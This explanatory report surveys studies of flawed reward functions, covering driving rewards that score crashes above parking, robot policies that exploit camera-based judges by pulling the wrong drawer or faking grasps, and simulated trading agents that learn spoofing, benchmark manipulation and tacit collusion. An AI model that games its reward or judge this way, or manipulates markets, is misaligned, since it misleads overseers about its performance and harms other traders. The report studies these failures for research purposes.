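| Four-legged robots | Three companies' own statements, cited by Tang and colleagues | Moves the legs to follow commands | Boston Dynamics mentions a performance objective in general terms |
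| Warehouse picking | Company web pages, cited by Tang and colleagues | Chooses a grasp | For research systems, typically a reward for lifting the object |
| Humanoids | Mostly demonstrations | Unclear | For research systems only |
| Driverless taxis | Waymo's posts, with more than 200 million miles driven | Drives with no human driver, subject to separate checks | Some criteria, but no formula or weights |
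| AI agents in UK finance | Regulators' survey, with detailed answers from 105 firms | Mostly recommends; 2% of firms report broad autonomy | No, and firms often know little about their suppliers' systems |
| Bank execution agents | Banks' announcements and press reports | Decides how to carry out an order that a person has approved | The general aim, but not the full reward |

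## What published reward functions show

Waymo does not publish the reward function it uses to train its cars, and banks do not publish the ones they use for their execution agents. Researchers often publish theirs, which lets readers look for flaws without building a car or running a simulator. A reader can imagine two drives, one clearly better than the other, and use the formula to calculate whether the better one scores higher.

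Knox and colleagues examined published reward functions for self-driving cars. Most of those they could test gave a higher score to a drive that ends in a crash than to leaving the car parked. These reward functions come from research, mostly with simulated cars, and nobody outside the companies knows whether the ones in products are better. The results still show how often skilled people get a reward function wrong and why the mistake may go unnoticed.

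### Eight checks on driving rewards

Knox and colleagues collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find from leading robotics and machine learning venues and some from venues devoted to driving. They picked ten for close study and applied eight checks to the reward functions. A reward function that fails any of the first four checks has a definite problem, while failing any of the last four is only a warning sign.

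| Check | What it looks for | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for rules of thumb rather than outcomes | 13 of 19 papers |
| Preference order | A worse drive that scores higher than a better one | 7 of 9 testable rewards |
| Risk tolerance | A crash rate that people would not accept | All 9 testable rewards |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour that the reward encourages | No catastrophic cases, one mild one |
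| Missing attributes | Outcomes people care about that earn or cost nothing | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Tuning the reward until the system behaves | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | Missing details of the learning problem | 9 of 10 papers |

Shaping means adding rewards for behaviour that usually helps, so that the system gets feedback long before it reaches its destination. The standard textbooks advise against this and recommend rewarding outcomes rather than the designer's idea of how to achieve them. The reward functions in the 13 papers included rewards for behaviour such as staying near the middle of the lane, overtaking or steering straight, and one penalised having the turn signal on.

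These habits are often good, but not in every situation. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. A term for fuel cost can also conflict with safety, but people do care about fuel, whereas they don't care about the middle of the lane for its own sake. A correctly weighted fuel term therefore makes the overall result better.

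Researchers know ways to add hints to a reward function, a practice called shaping, without changing which policies are best. Eight of the ten closely studied papers used shaping, but none of the eight discussed a guarantee that the best policies would stay the same or separated the hints from the real goal.

Deciding what counts as a hint takes some judgement. Knox and colleagues did not count two further papers among the 13 because it was arguable whether their rewards included hints. One reward encouraged the car to keep right when the lane was free, which is a rule of thumb in some US states and the law in others.

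### A crash or a parked car

The preference check compares two cars. One drives well until it crashes halfway through its trip, and the other never leaves its parking space.

Suppose a designer gives a simulated car 1 point for every metre of a 1 km trip and deducts 100 points for a crash. A car that crashes halfway earns 500 points and loses 100, for a total of 400. A car that stays parked scores 0, which is lower, even though almost anyone would prefer it to the car that crashes.

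Raising the penalty to 1,000 points corrects the order, because the crash now scores −500. The designer can then ask how often the car could crash before parking became the better option. Let p be the share of trips that succeed. Driving and parking score the same on average when

$$1000\,p - 500\,(1 - p) = 0$$

which gives p = 1/3. In three typical trips the car completes 1 km once and crashes after half a kilometre twice. That makes two crashes in 2 km, or one per kilometre. Knox and colleagues use a general formula for this:

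$$\text{km per crash} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) \times \text{trip length}$$

Under this reward, a policy that crashes slightly less than once per kilometre scores higher than staying parked. Here the break-even distance between crashes, in kilometres, is the penalty divided by 1,000, so a designer who wanted at least 2,000 km between crashes would have to set the penalty at 2 million points.

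Knox and colleagues could apply the test to nine of the ten rewards, since collisions seemed impossible in the tenth task. Seven of the nine scored the crash higher than the parked car. One of those seven came from a racing video game, where road safety doesn't matter, so six out of eight is probably the fairer count. The two rewards that passed were still very lenient, with break-even points of 0.11 km and about 1 km per crash.

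For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash by multiplying that age group's rate of police-reported crashes by 37, the assumed effect of alcohol. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a policy could crash about 2,000 times as often as these teenagers and still score as well as one that stays parked.

In one of the ten papers, Liang and colleagues rewarded their simulated car for its speed ten times a second. At 60 km/h it earned 60 points each time, and it lost 100 points for hitting a pedestrian, so two tenths of a second of driving more than made up for the collision. The original reward for CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gave 1 point per metre. According to Knox and colleagues, it deducted 0.00002 points for completely wrecking the car, the same amount the car earned by driving a fiftieth of a millimetre.

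In the invented example with the small penalty, a safe trip scores 1,000 and a crash 400, so the reward favours finishing safely when the policy can. The flaw matters when a safe arrival is unlikely. In a blizzard, when a sensible person would stay at home, this reward would favour setting off even if a crash were certain. The flaw may never show if the simulator has no blizzards, or if someone other than the policy decides when the car goes out.

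A reasonable objection to the test is that a car crashes constantly early in training, and if each crash carries a very large penalty, the car may learn to stay parked and never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. Either might work, but they left it to others to demonstrate this in practice.

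Other papers have similar weaknesses. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) cites a dozen that apply the same fixed penalty to any collision, so a bump in a car park receives the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Nine papers left out comfort. Many measured progress by speed or distance travelled, which can reward a car for driving away from its destination.

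One of the two rewards that passed the parked-car test handled collisions better because its penalty increased with speed. The penalty was 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the speed in metres per second, which gives 4,500 points for a collision at 2 m/s and 100,500 for one at 10 m/s.

### What trial and error removes

Knox and colleagues found no "blatantly catastrophic" loopholes in the driving research they reviewed, even though the reward functions were badly flawed. They suggest that trial and error had probably removed such loopholes.

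All eight teams that explained how they designed their rewards described much the same process. They wrote down a formula, trained a policy and watched it drive. If they disliked the result, they changed the weights or the terms and trained again. They would have corrected obvious failures after the first round. The published reward is the last version, and readers never learn about the failures that led to it.

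This is only a guess about the cause, since Knox and colleagues did not have the earlier versions to compare, but it is plausible and bears on the lack of public cases. Companies that train robots very likely tune their rewards too, and they test more than academics do. This tuning catches whatever looks wrong during the tests but misses flaws that the tests never trigger, such as a crash penalty too small to keep the car off the road in a blizzard.

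It can also miss a flaw whose effects look normal. Knox and colleagues count one case from the racing game as a learned loophole. The car was rewarded for staying near the middle of the track, so it stayed there. It drove well, but this was not the fastest way round.

Knox and colleagues also suspect that designers usually train the final policy for longer than the trial versions used to tune and check the reward. This would give the final policy more chances to find a loophole than any trial version had. Larger networks had a similar effect in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation.

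### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

It is hard to say how often tuning leaves a wrong reward in place, because nobody has written down the right one for most real tasks. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by giving 30 people a task with a known answer. The participants came from four American research universities, and all had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. The word "experts" slightly overstates their experience, since 17 were PhD students and 12 were master's students or undergraduates.

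The task takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent has 200 steps and should be hungry for as few of them as possible. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at every step it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty. Each participant had an hour to choose a learning algorithm and its settings, and to write a reward by assigning a number to each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither.

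A simple, correct reward was available. It gives 1 point for every step on which the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise, and any of the algorithms on offer could learn from it. Even so, 97% of the participants added their own hints, and 53% ended up with a reward whose best policy was not the intended one in every layout of the grid.

One participant assigned a reward of −1 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the values look sensible. Drinking earns the agent about 0.3 per step, while walking to the food could leave it hungry and thirsty far from the water, at −1 per step.

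The participant had ranked the four states from best to worst, as 83% of the group did at some point. But a learning algorithm adds up rewards over time, so a small reward that the agent can collect at every step may outweigh a large one that is harder to reach. Only 30% of the participants said anything suggesting they had considered this.

Whether a wrong reward caused visible failures depended on the layout. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right policy when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. A designer who tested an easy layout could see the agent eat and drink as intended and reasonably conclude that the reward was fine. This is the best available evidence that tuning can remove visible failures while leaving the reward wrong.

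Tuning also tied the rewards to particular algorithms. Participants tried an average of about four rewards. Booth and colleagues selected the 22 people who had tried several and whose final choice worked in at least the easiest layout, then retested all their rewards with three standard algorithms. For 15 of them, an earlier reward did much better than the final one with at least one algorithm. One participant had dropped a reward that scored about 138,000 and chosen one that scored about 1,000 with the same algorithm.

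In a separate experiment without participants, Booth and colleagues compared 5,196 rewards for the same task under different training settings. Which rewards worked best under one setting barely predicted which worked best under another. A robot company that changes its learning algorithm but keeps its old, tuned reward could therefore find that the reward no longer works well.

The 53% is not an estimate for commercial products. A product team has months rather than an hour and can run far more tests. But the study's task was also much easier than driving or warehouse work, with four numbers to choose and a goal that fits in one sentence. Tuning is also common outside the study; in Booth and colleagues' survey of 24 other practitioners, 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error.

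### A simpler reward for driving

If long lists of reward terms cause trouble, designers can use fewer terms. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated car mainly on the share of its route that it completed. Completing the whole route earns 100 points. While the car commits a minor offence such as speeding, it earns only a fraction of the usual points. Crashing or running a red light ends the drive and deducts 1 point.

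The new reward replaced that of an earlier system called Roach, which rewarded the car at every moment for driving at the right speed. Hand-written rules set that speed to zero at a red light, so a car stopped there received the full reward. Lights in the simulator stay red for a long time and green only briefly. Some policies learned to sit through the green light and wait for the next red one, because this gave them steady reward with no risk of a collision.

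This meets all four conditions for specification gaming, though only in a simulator. With further training, many of the policies stopped waiting at green lights but still slowed down as they approached them, presumably to improve their chances of catching the next red. In one example, the car slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second before a green light and sped up to 5 after it. This later behaviour is more relevant to the missing public cases, because a passenger on a real street would probably take it for caution.

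The new reward closes the loophole because each route is worth 100 points in total, and the car earns none of them by waiting. The car's driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for offences, was 64 out of 100, compared with 22 for Roach. It also hit other vehicles about a seventh as often. The reward does not account for all of the improvement, since the new car also had 30 times as much training data and could see further.

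The comparison is fairer in smaller runs, but the result is less clear. With the usual training settings, the simple reward did worse than the old one, scoring 21 against 34. When Jaeger and colleagues used four times as much data per policy update, the simple reward rose to 38 and the old one fell to 2. Which reward did better depended on the training settings, much as Booth and colleagues had found on their grid.

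The simple reward also fails the parked-car test. A car that crashes halfway has earned 50 points and loses 1, so it scores 49, while a parked car scores 0. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately kept the penalty small so that the policy wouldn't learn to stay parked early in training. The trained car still crashes much less than its predecessor, because a car that crashes halfway also loses the chance to earn the other 50 points. The parked-car test is therefore a poor guide to how safely a policy drives in the conditions it trained for. It is more useful for predicting what the policy would do if it could only choose between a very risky drive and not driving.

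Jaeger and colleagues also discuss a reward with the opposite flaw. Lu and colleagues penalised collisions and leaving the road but gave no reward for progress, so in traffic that reacts to the car, it could score perfectly by standing still. Their car learned to drive anyway, partly because it was also trained by imitation, and partly because the recorded traffic in its simulator would run into a stationary car. Someone who saw only the car's driving would not have guessed that its reward omitted progress. Waymo also combines imitation with rewards, so its cars' good driving is similarly weak evidence about the quality of its reward.

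Jaeger and colleagues got all their results in simulators and left the transfer to real cars for later work. On the main benchmark, a planner with hand-written rules scored 73, still better than the trained car, although the planner had information about the test scenarios that no real car would have.

### A trading score that hides rare losses

Rewards for trading look easier to write than rewards for driving because trading profit is already measured in money. A driving reward has to combine delays, fines, frightened passengers and injuries, which have no common unit, so Knox and colleagues suggest giving every outcome of a drive a dollar value.

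But investors care about risk as well as profit, and risk is harder to put into a formula. A common choice is the Sharpe ratio, which is the average excess return divided by its standard deviation. The excess return is what an investment earns above a safe alternative such as government bonds, and the standard deviation measures how much the excess return varies. Two invented examples show how a program that maximises this ratio could go wrong.

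Suppose a fund beats the safe return by 3% in half of all months and falls short of it by 1% in the other half. Its average excess return is 1% and the standard deviation is 2%, so its monthly Sharpe ratio is 0.5. The trading program can also sell insurance against a market crash, which happens in one month out of a hundred. Buyers pay the fund 0.5% of its value every month, and the fund pays out 60% of its value in a crash. The fund loses money on this insurance on average, because the payouts average 0.6% a month.

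In a month without a crash, the fund now earns either 3.5% or −0.5%. The average rises to 1.5% and the standard deviation stays at 2%, so the ratio rises to 0.75. The chance of three years without a crash is about 70%. A program trained on three such years would learn to sell the insurance, and to sell more of it if allowed.

| | Average monthly excess return | Standard deviation | Sharpe ratio |
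|---|---|---|---|
| Original fund | 1% | 2% | 0.5 |
| With insurance sales, no crash in the data | 1.5% | 2% | 0.75 |
| With insurance sales, crashes at their true frequency | 0.9% | 6.3% | 0.14 |

More data would solve this problem, because the Sharpe ratio falls to 0.14 once crashes appear as often as they really happen. But the ratio also treats a large gain as a kind of risk, which even perfect data would not fix. Suppose someone gives the original fund a free lottery ticket that adds 20% in one month out of a hundred. The average excess return rises to 1.2%, but the standard deviation rises to 2.8%, so the ratio drops from 0.5 to about 0.43. A program maximising the ratio would reject the ticket, while any investor would rather keep it. The Sharpe ratio therefore fails the same kind of preference check as the driving rewards.

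Finance researchers have long known about this, and human fund managers can use the same tricks. Goetzmann, Ingersoll, Spiegel and Welch (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, showed that managers can game the Sharpe ratio and several other popular measures, even when trading is expensive.

Not every trading reward has this weakness. The reward for Cheridito and Weiss's selling agent, for example, has no term for variability that the agent could exploit. The danger is greater for programs that choose their own investments and can trade options or other contracts that work like insurance. If such a program sold crash insurance to improve its score, its record would look excellent for years. When the crash came, outsiders would see one of many funds that had lost a lot of money, and they would have no particular reason to suspect its reward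 function.

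## Experiments with robots and simulated vehicles

Researchers can find an error in a reward function by reading it, but they have to train a policy to see how the error affects its behavior. Nearly all the early cases from robotics laboratories were simulated. In 2026, several research teams reported similar failures on physical robot arms, where a neural network scored the robot's performance from camera footage.

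### A flipped block and a hovering hand

In one of the best-known simulated cases, from 2017, a robot arm flipped a red Lego block instead of stacking it on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this reward did not require the top face to be above the bottom face, or the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Both requirements are easy to write down once someone has seen the arm flip the block.

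The other example is the hand that hovered in front of the camera and only seemed to grasp an object. Its reward came from a model trained on human feedback, not from a written formula. People can correct a reward model with more feedback once they notice this kind of behavior, but from that camera angle the hand appeared to have succeeded.

The reward for the block accurately measured the wrong thing. Most of the recent cases are more like the hand, where the people judging it wanted the right outcome but couldn't see whether it had happened.

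### The wrong drawer

In simulation, software can read exactly how far a drawer is open. With a physical robot, someone usually has to label each attempt or write a scoring rule by hand, and *RoboReward* (2026) describes the labelling as labour-intensive and the rules as brittle. Researchers therefore increasingly use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, to score a video of the robot against a written instruction, and they use that score as the reward.

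In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested such a judge on a robot arm that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The drawer above it was already partly open. The judge, a model called Robometer, received eight video frames and the instruction, and estimated the probability that the robot had succeeded. Luo and colleagues further trained a policy that had learned from demonstrations, using a simulator and this probability as the only reward. For comparison, they trained the same starting policy with a reward based on how far the middle drawer had actually opened.

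They then ran the policies on a physical arm, with no further training, and classified each attempt by how far the drawers had moved.

| Policy | Opened the middle drawer | Pulled the upper drawer instead | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 13 | 10 | 120 |
| Trained on the judge's score | 21 | 29 | 120 |
| Trained on the true drawer position | 24 | 12 | 120 |

Training on the judge's score made the arm better at its task but nearly tripled its wrong-drawer failures. The two trained policies differed by 14 percentage points (95% interval 4 to 25), so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

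The case meets all four conditions for specification gaming. The perception error was in the reward, and the policy learned to pull the upper drawer because doing so earned a high score. The case comes from a physical machine, though the policy learned in a simulator.

The judge made the same mistake with real video. When Luo and colleagues used it to score recordings of the starting policy on the physical arm, the average score was 0.59 for wrong-drawer failures, 0.34 for successes and 0.01 for all other failures.

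### Why success and failure rose together

Engineers usually check a learned judge by testing whether it scores successes above failures and whether the robot succeeds more often as training goes on. Robometer passed both checks in the simulated drawer task. It scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 85% of the time. For wrong-drawer failures alone, the figure was only 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The overall figure was high because the arm achieved very little in most failures, which made them easy to recognise.

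Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that penalises a policy for moving too far from its starting behaviour. Under the best policy for such a penalty, the share of each kind of outcome changes roughly as

$$\text{new share} \propto \text{old share} \times e^{\text{score}/\beta}$$

where β is the strength of the penalty. At the start, 17% of the simulated attempts were successes with an average score of 0.64, and 14% were wrong-drawer failures with an average of 0.61. The other 69% must have averaged about 0.18, since the overall mean was 0.32. Suppose every attempt scored exactly its group's average and β was 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration. Successes would rise to 30% and wrong-drawer failures to 23%. In the actual runs they reached about 27% and 25%.

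Under light training, an outcome becomes more common if it scores above the policy's current average. A wrong-drawer failure can therefore become more common even if it scores lower than a success, as long as it scores higher than the many attempts in which little happens.

To test this explanation, Luo and colleagues predicted the results of a second simulated task before training anything. The robot had to stack a red cube while another cube lay nearby, with the cubes in one of three arrangements. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the arrangement where the researchers expected trouble, and fell from 18% to zero in the other two.

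Heavier optimisation can produce a much more obvious failure. In one simulated drawer experiment, training could steer the policy only by choosing among 24 fixed patterns of random noise. Successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, and wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54. An engineer would stop that run at once, but the milder failure is more likely to be missed because the success rate goes up.

### Learning on the physical robot

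Other teams have used learned judges to train physical robots directly. *Robometer* (2026), which introduced the judge that Luo and colleagues later tested, describes further training of π0, a general-purpose robot model that follows written instructions. The judge supplied the reward and determined when each attempt was over, and people only had to reset the scene between attempts.

Training with an earlier judge, also called RoboReward, raised π0's success rate on one task from 20% to 55%, while training with Robometer raised it to 85%. The paper attributes the difference to RoboReward often giving its highest score when the robot did the wrong task, such as picking up the wrong object. These scores ended attempts early and reinforced the mistake. On a two-stage task, RoboReward left the success rate at 20%, while Robometer raised it to 70%.

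These rates come from 20 trials each, and the paper's researchers were promoting their own judge. The explanation is still believable because Luo and colleagues later found much the same fault in both models. In their test on simulated drawer attempts, Robometer's published success rule accepted 89% of wrong-drawer failures and only 73% of real successes.

Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *SOLE-R1*, in which robots began with random movements and learned only from a judge's running estimate of progress. The 40 tasks, six of them on a physical robot, included picking up a can and inserting a pipe into an opening. The robots reached a 50% success rate on only seven tasks with GPT-5 as the judge and on five with Gemini 3 Pro.

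Many of the failures had a high predicted score and almost no true success. Schroeder and colleagues reviewed 100 recorded attempts by hand and gave each failure a main cause. For GPT-5, the most common cause, at 42%, was reporting success that the images contradicted. For example, the general-purpose judges treated a hidden object as lifted, or a gripper close to an object as holding it. The policies learned to arrange the objects or the camera to produce such mistakes, much as the simulated hand did in 2017.

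The 100 attempts include both simulated and physical tasks, so the 42% is not a figure for hardware alone. Each physical task had only one training run. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro date from 2025, and newer models may judge better.

Schroeder and colleagues' own judge reached 50% on 24 tasks, and only 9% of its failures came from false reports of success. Its training data included many clumsy and failed attempts. When the researchers removed the genuine failures, policies exploited the judge more often. A judge trained mostly on expert demonstrations may never have had to distinguish a gripper near a handle from one pulling it. The researchers warn that policies could exploit the judge's errors even with the full training data, and that physical robots need separate safety measures.

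*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports the same pattern in an agent trained to assemble a nut using only a vision-language model's scores. The scores rose throughout training, but the agent never completed the task.

### Simulator exploits and reward exploits

A real robot that copied the simulated robot's way of sliding along on hooked legs would probably fall over, because the trick relied on faulty physics. Flipping a real block, however, would raise its bottom face just as it does in simulation. People often call both kinds of case reward hacking, but they lead to different expectations about deployed robots.

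Simulator exploits now also occur in world models, neural networks that generate video of what would follow from a robot's actions. Some researchers train robot policies inside these models, and a policy earns a reward when the video shows a success, even if that success would not really happen. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows a grasp that succeeds in the generated video and fails on the real robot. Each new piece of video builds on earlier generated frames, so small errors accumulate. Training also pushes the policy towards actions that were rare in the world model's data, and the model predicts the results of those actions less accurately.

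The result is usually a robot that cannot do its job. In one comparison on a standard set of simulated tasks, an older world-model method did not improve the 13.8% success rate on long tasks. Jiang and colleagues raised it to 35.8%, partly by starting the generated videos close to the difficult moments and retraining the world model on the improved policy's attempts.

The cases can be sorted by asking whether the trick would still earn the reward on a real machine.

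| Case | What earned the reward | Type | Would it work on a real machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped block | Height of the bottom face | Reward exploit | Yes, if the reward used the same measurement |
| Hovering hand | A model trained on human judgements | Reward exploit | Yes, from a similar camera angle |
| Wrong drawer | A judge's score for eight video frames | Reward exploit | Yes, as the physical trials showed |
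| Boat circling in a racing game | Hitting targets along the course | Reward exploit | Yes, if the targets came back |
| Car waiting at green lights | Standing still at red lights | Reward exploit | Partly, since the simulated lights stayed red unusually long |
| Sliding walker | Movement made possible by faulty physics | Simulator exploit | No |
| Grasp in generated video | Success that the world model invented | Simulator exploit | No |

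Engineers would discover the failures in the last two rows the first time they tried the policy on hardware, so critics are right that simulations overstate the problem in those cases. The objection doesn't apply to the first three rows, and the drawer experiment is a rare direct comparison between simulation and hardware. Training on the judge's score instead of the true reward increased wrong-drawer failures by about 9 percentage points in simulation and 14 on the physical arm. The uncertainty is too large to say that the effect grew, but it clearly persisted. The physical cabinet and cameras closely matched the simulated ones, which probably helped the behaviour carry over.

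Simulations may also understate the problem. A simulated robot's reward can use the exact position of every object, while a physical robot's reward often depends on cameras that the gripper can block. But a robot that learns only on hardware makes far fewer attempts, so it has fewer chances to find a loophole. *Robometer*'s single-stage training took at most 45 minutes, whereas each of Luo and colleagues' main training runs used 5,040 simulated attempts. Walking robots are usually trained in simulation before the finished policy is copied to a physical robot, which allows a long search for loopholes before the policy runs on hardware.

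### Attempts to measure how often it happens

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, tried to measure how often reward hacking occurred across 15 simulated environments, including Atari games and walking creatures. They reported it in 21.3% of the 2,156 episodes (single attempts at a task or plays of a game) that experts had labelled. The rate was 28.7% for the Atari games and 16.2% for the physics-based movement tasks.

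A panel of five researchers and practitioners agreed on the true objective for each environment. Three experts then labelled some of the episodes, and their labels agreed closely. Shihab and colleagues counted each of the other 13,091 episodes as a case if at least three of their six automatic detectors flagged it. The overall rate was 23.7%, but they acknowledge that using detectors to create the labels is circular.

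The expert labels depend heavily on what the panel decided the true objective was. For the movement tasks, it included energy efficiency, although the usual reward is mainly for moving forward. A creature that ran fast but wasted energy might therefore count as hacking even though it did what the task's designers wanted. Three of the 15 environments were also built to provoke hacking, so the overall rate is a poor guide to ordinary tasks.

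Some of the study's numbers are hard to reconcile. It used 15 environments and five algorithms, with ten runs of each combination, so 15,247 episodes would be about 20 per run. Yet Shihab and colleagues say that hacking usually emerged between episodes 200 and 800. They may have kept only a sample of each run. In one place, they also describe the 2,156 labelled episodes as free of hacking and use them as normal examples to train another detector. The 21.3% should not be quoted as a general rate.

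Luo and colleagues' labels are more reliable because they depend on where the objects ended up. In the restricted version of their training, wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of 29 simulated test settings. This is not a general rate either, partly because the tasks deliberately included a tempting wrong object. The frequency also depended heavily on the pairing of task and judge. With Robometer as the judge, all five drawer settings were affected, but none of the six were with an older judge that compared only the final image with the instruction. A robot maker could therefore learn very little about its own tasks from an average over other people's.

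### What a laboratory can see

Laboratory researchers can let a policy fail thousands of times. In one part of their study, Luo and colleagues evaluated 20,992 simulated attempts and could replay the same starting conditions before and after training. Across five runs, 302 attempts that had previously achieved little became successes, and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. The researchers also knew the reward and could train a second policy on the true objective for comparison. Without that comparison, the extra wrong-drawer failures might have looked like a side effect of training the arm to pull harder on drawers.

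The effect was easy to miss on hardware, even in a laboratory. An earlier test by the same team used 40 physical trials per policy. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 9 to 15 after training on the judge's score, compared with 7 after training on the true reward. These counts were too small to rule out chance, and the team needed the larger experiment to settle the question.

Researchers also have good reason to publish such failures, because flaws in an existing reward model show why a new one is needed. *Robometer* documented RoboReward's mistakes, and Schroeder and colleagues then reported that policies trained with Robometer failed on most of their tasks. Luo and colleagues used Robometer's mistakes to introduce a check that engineers can run before training and a way to repair the reward.

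The owner of a household robot has none of these advantages. After a software update, the robot might open both the right drawer and the wrong one more often than before. The old version sometimes pulled the wrong drawer too. The owner can't see the score that either action earned in training and has no second robot trained on a better reward to compare it with. They would probably report that the robot has trouble telling drawers apart.

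## Experiments with simulated trading agents

A robot arm trained with rewards from a camera-based system can go wrong because the system misclassifies what happened. Simulated trading agents rarely have this problem, since the simulator records exactly how much money each trade made. Some agents rewarded for profit have still misled other traders, distorted prices or avoided competing with each other. It is debatable whether their reward was wrong, because trading firms want profit.

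### How a simulated market works

Recorded prices do not react to an agent's orders, so a simulated market needs other traders and a rule that turns everyone's orders into a price. The rule is often based on an order book, the list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet.

Whether a simulated agent profits from manipulating the market depends as much on the other traders as on the agent's reward rule. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, by Wang and Wellman, simulates some traders who ignore the order book and others who use it to predict prices. Spoofing means misleading other traders by placing orders one doesn't intend to carry out. It can fool only the traders who use the book, so spoofing would never be profitable in a simulation without them.

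At each step the agent receives a few numbers, such as the last price and its private information. It chooses an order, the market sets a price, and the agent's profit or loss is its reward.

### When spoofing pays

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) examines when a trader that wants its investments to grow would choose to spoof. The trader is building up its holdings of two contracts while prices rise. At one point nobody is selling the contract it needs. It can reach its target through four honest trades, or in two steps by placing a large fake order to sell and cancelling it once the price has reacted.

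Each step costs 1 point, and points lose 5% of their value for every step of delay. If the trader earns 1 point per step forever after reaching its target, which is an assumption that fits the published results, the target is worth 20 points on arrival. The two routes are then worth

$$\text{spoofing: } -1 - 0.95 + 0.95^2 \times 20 \approx 16.1$$

$$\text{honest: } -1 - 0.95 - 0.95^2 - 0.95^3 + 0.95^4 \times 20 \approx 12.6$$

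Martínez-Miranda and colleagues then added a fine, which raised the cost of every manipulative action from 1 to 4.53. Spoofing disappeared from the best strategy. On the assumption above, the two routes break even at a cost of about 4.52, so the fine was only just large enough. It also applied every time, whereas a regulator that caught one spoof in ten would need a fine about ten times as large to have the same average effect.

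Making the fake orders less reliable was less effective at discouraging spoofing, which remained among the best actions in some situations even when it had only a 10% chance of changing market conditions.

This model doesn't show that an agent would discover spoofing by itself, because the trader was given spoofing actions and the researchers calculated its best strategy from a complete description of the market. They also chose a layout in which manipulation could be profitable, and acknowledge that it might not be in a more complex one. In a separate simulation with stock index prices, spoofing earned an average of 7.68% over 92 days, compared with 6.85% for honest trading and 5.83% for buying and holding. The standard deviation was about 6 percentage points for both spoofing and honest trading, so the advantage of spoofing was small compared with the variation.

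David Byrd's *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022) comes closer to showing discovery. Byrd rewarded an agent for profit in a simulated stock market, and it learned to spoof. He then used a detector, trained on the trades of a hand-written spoofing program, to reduce the agent's reward for similar behaviour. With this penalty, the agent avoided spoofing and still made money, though less than spoofing would have earned. A detector like this may miss kinds of manipulation that were not in its training examples, much as the robots' learned judges missed some failures.

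### A losing trade that pays elsewhere

A financial benchmark is a published figure, such as a reference interest rate, that contracts use to determine payments. In *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman point out that benchmarks are often based on data from parties with a reason to manipulate them.

*Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) tested manipulative strategies in a simulated market, including some produced by deep reinforcement learning. The manipulator did worse on its trades but gained significantly more from the benchmark. For example, suppose a trader holds a contract that pays $10,000 for every cent the benchmark rises. If it loses $2,000 by buying shares at poor prices and this pushes the benchmark up by one cent, it makes $8,000 overall.

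Anyone who saw only the share trades would probably conclude that the agent was bad at trading. Its behaviour makes sense only to someone who knows about the contract and that its payments count towards the reward. Shearer and Rauterberg conclude that the losers include the rest of the market and, under natural assumptions, outsiders who had invested on the other side of the benchmark.

### Two traders who hold back

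A single manipulator needs someone to mislead, but two agents can also raise their profits by competing less with each other. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies this in a simulated market where two learning agents act as speculators. Both know what an asset will be worth at the end of the current period. They trade alongside a noise trader, who places random orders, and investors who respond to the asset's price but not to information about its value. A market maker sets the price based on data from the previous 10,000 periods. Each speculator's reward is its order multiplied by the difference between the asset's value and its price.

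Buying a lot of an undervalued asset raises its price, which reduces the profit on every share. Suppose the asset is worth $1 more than usual and each share the speculators buy raises its price by one cent.

| | A buys | B buys | Price rises by | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B compete | 33.3 | 33.3 | 67 cents | $11.11 | $11.11 |
| A and B act as a cartel | 25 | 25 | 50 cents | $12.50 | $12.50 |
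| A breaks ranks | 37.5 | 25 | 62.5 cents | $14.06 | $9.38 |

Both speculators do better if both hold back, but each can gain in the short run by buying more. Human traders would usually need an agreement, or at least an understanding, to resist this temptation. The agents in the experiment could not communicate, and neither knew how the other was trading.

In a market with little noise, the agents earned about 10% more on average than two competitors would. That is about three quarters of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level, because a cartel of two earns only an eighth more than two competitors, as the table shows. Each agent made an average profit of about 54 units per period, nearly all of it from the investors who ignored the news.

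### Q-learning step by step

The agents used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Each agent kept a table estimating the total future profit from placing each possible order in each possible situation. A situation consisted of the last price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value, rounded to 31, 10 and 10 levels respectively. With 15 possible order sizes, the table had 46,500 cells.

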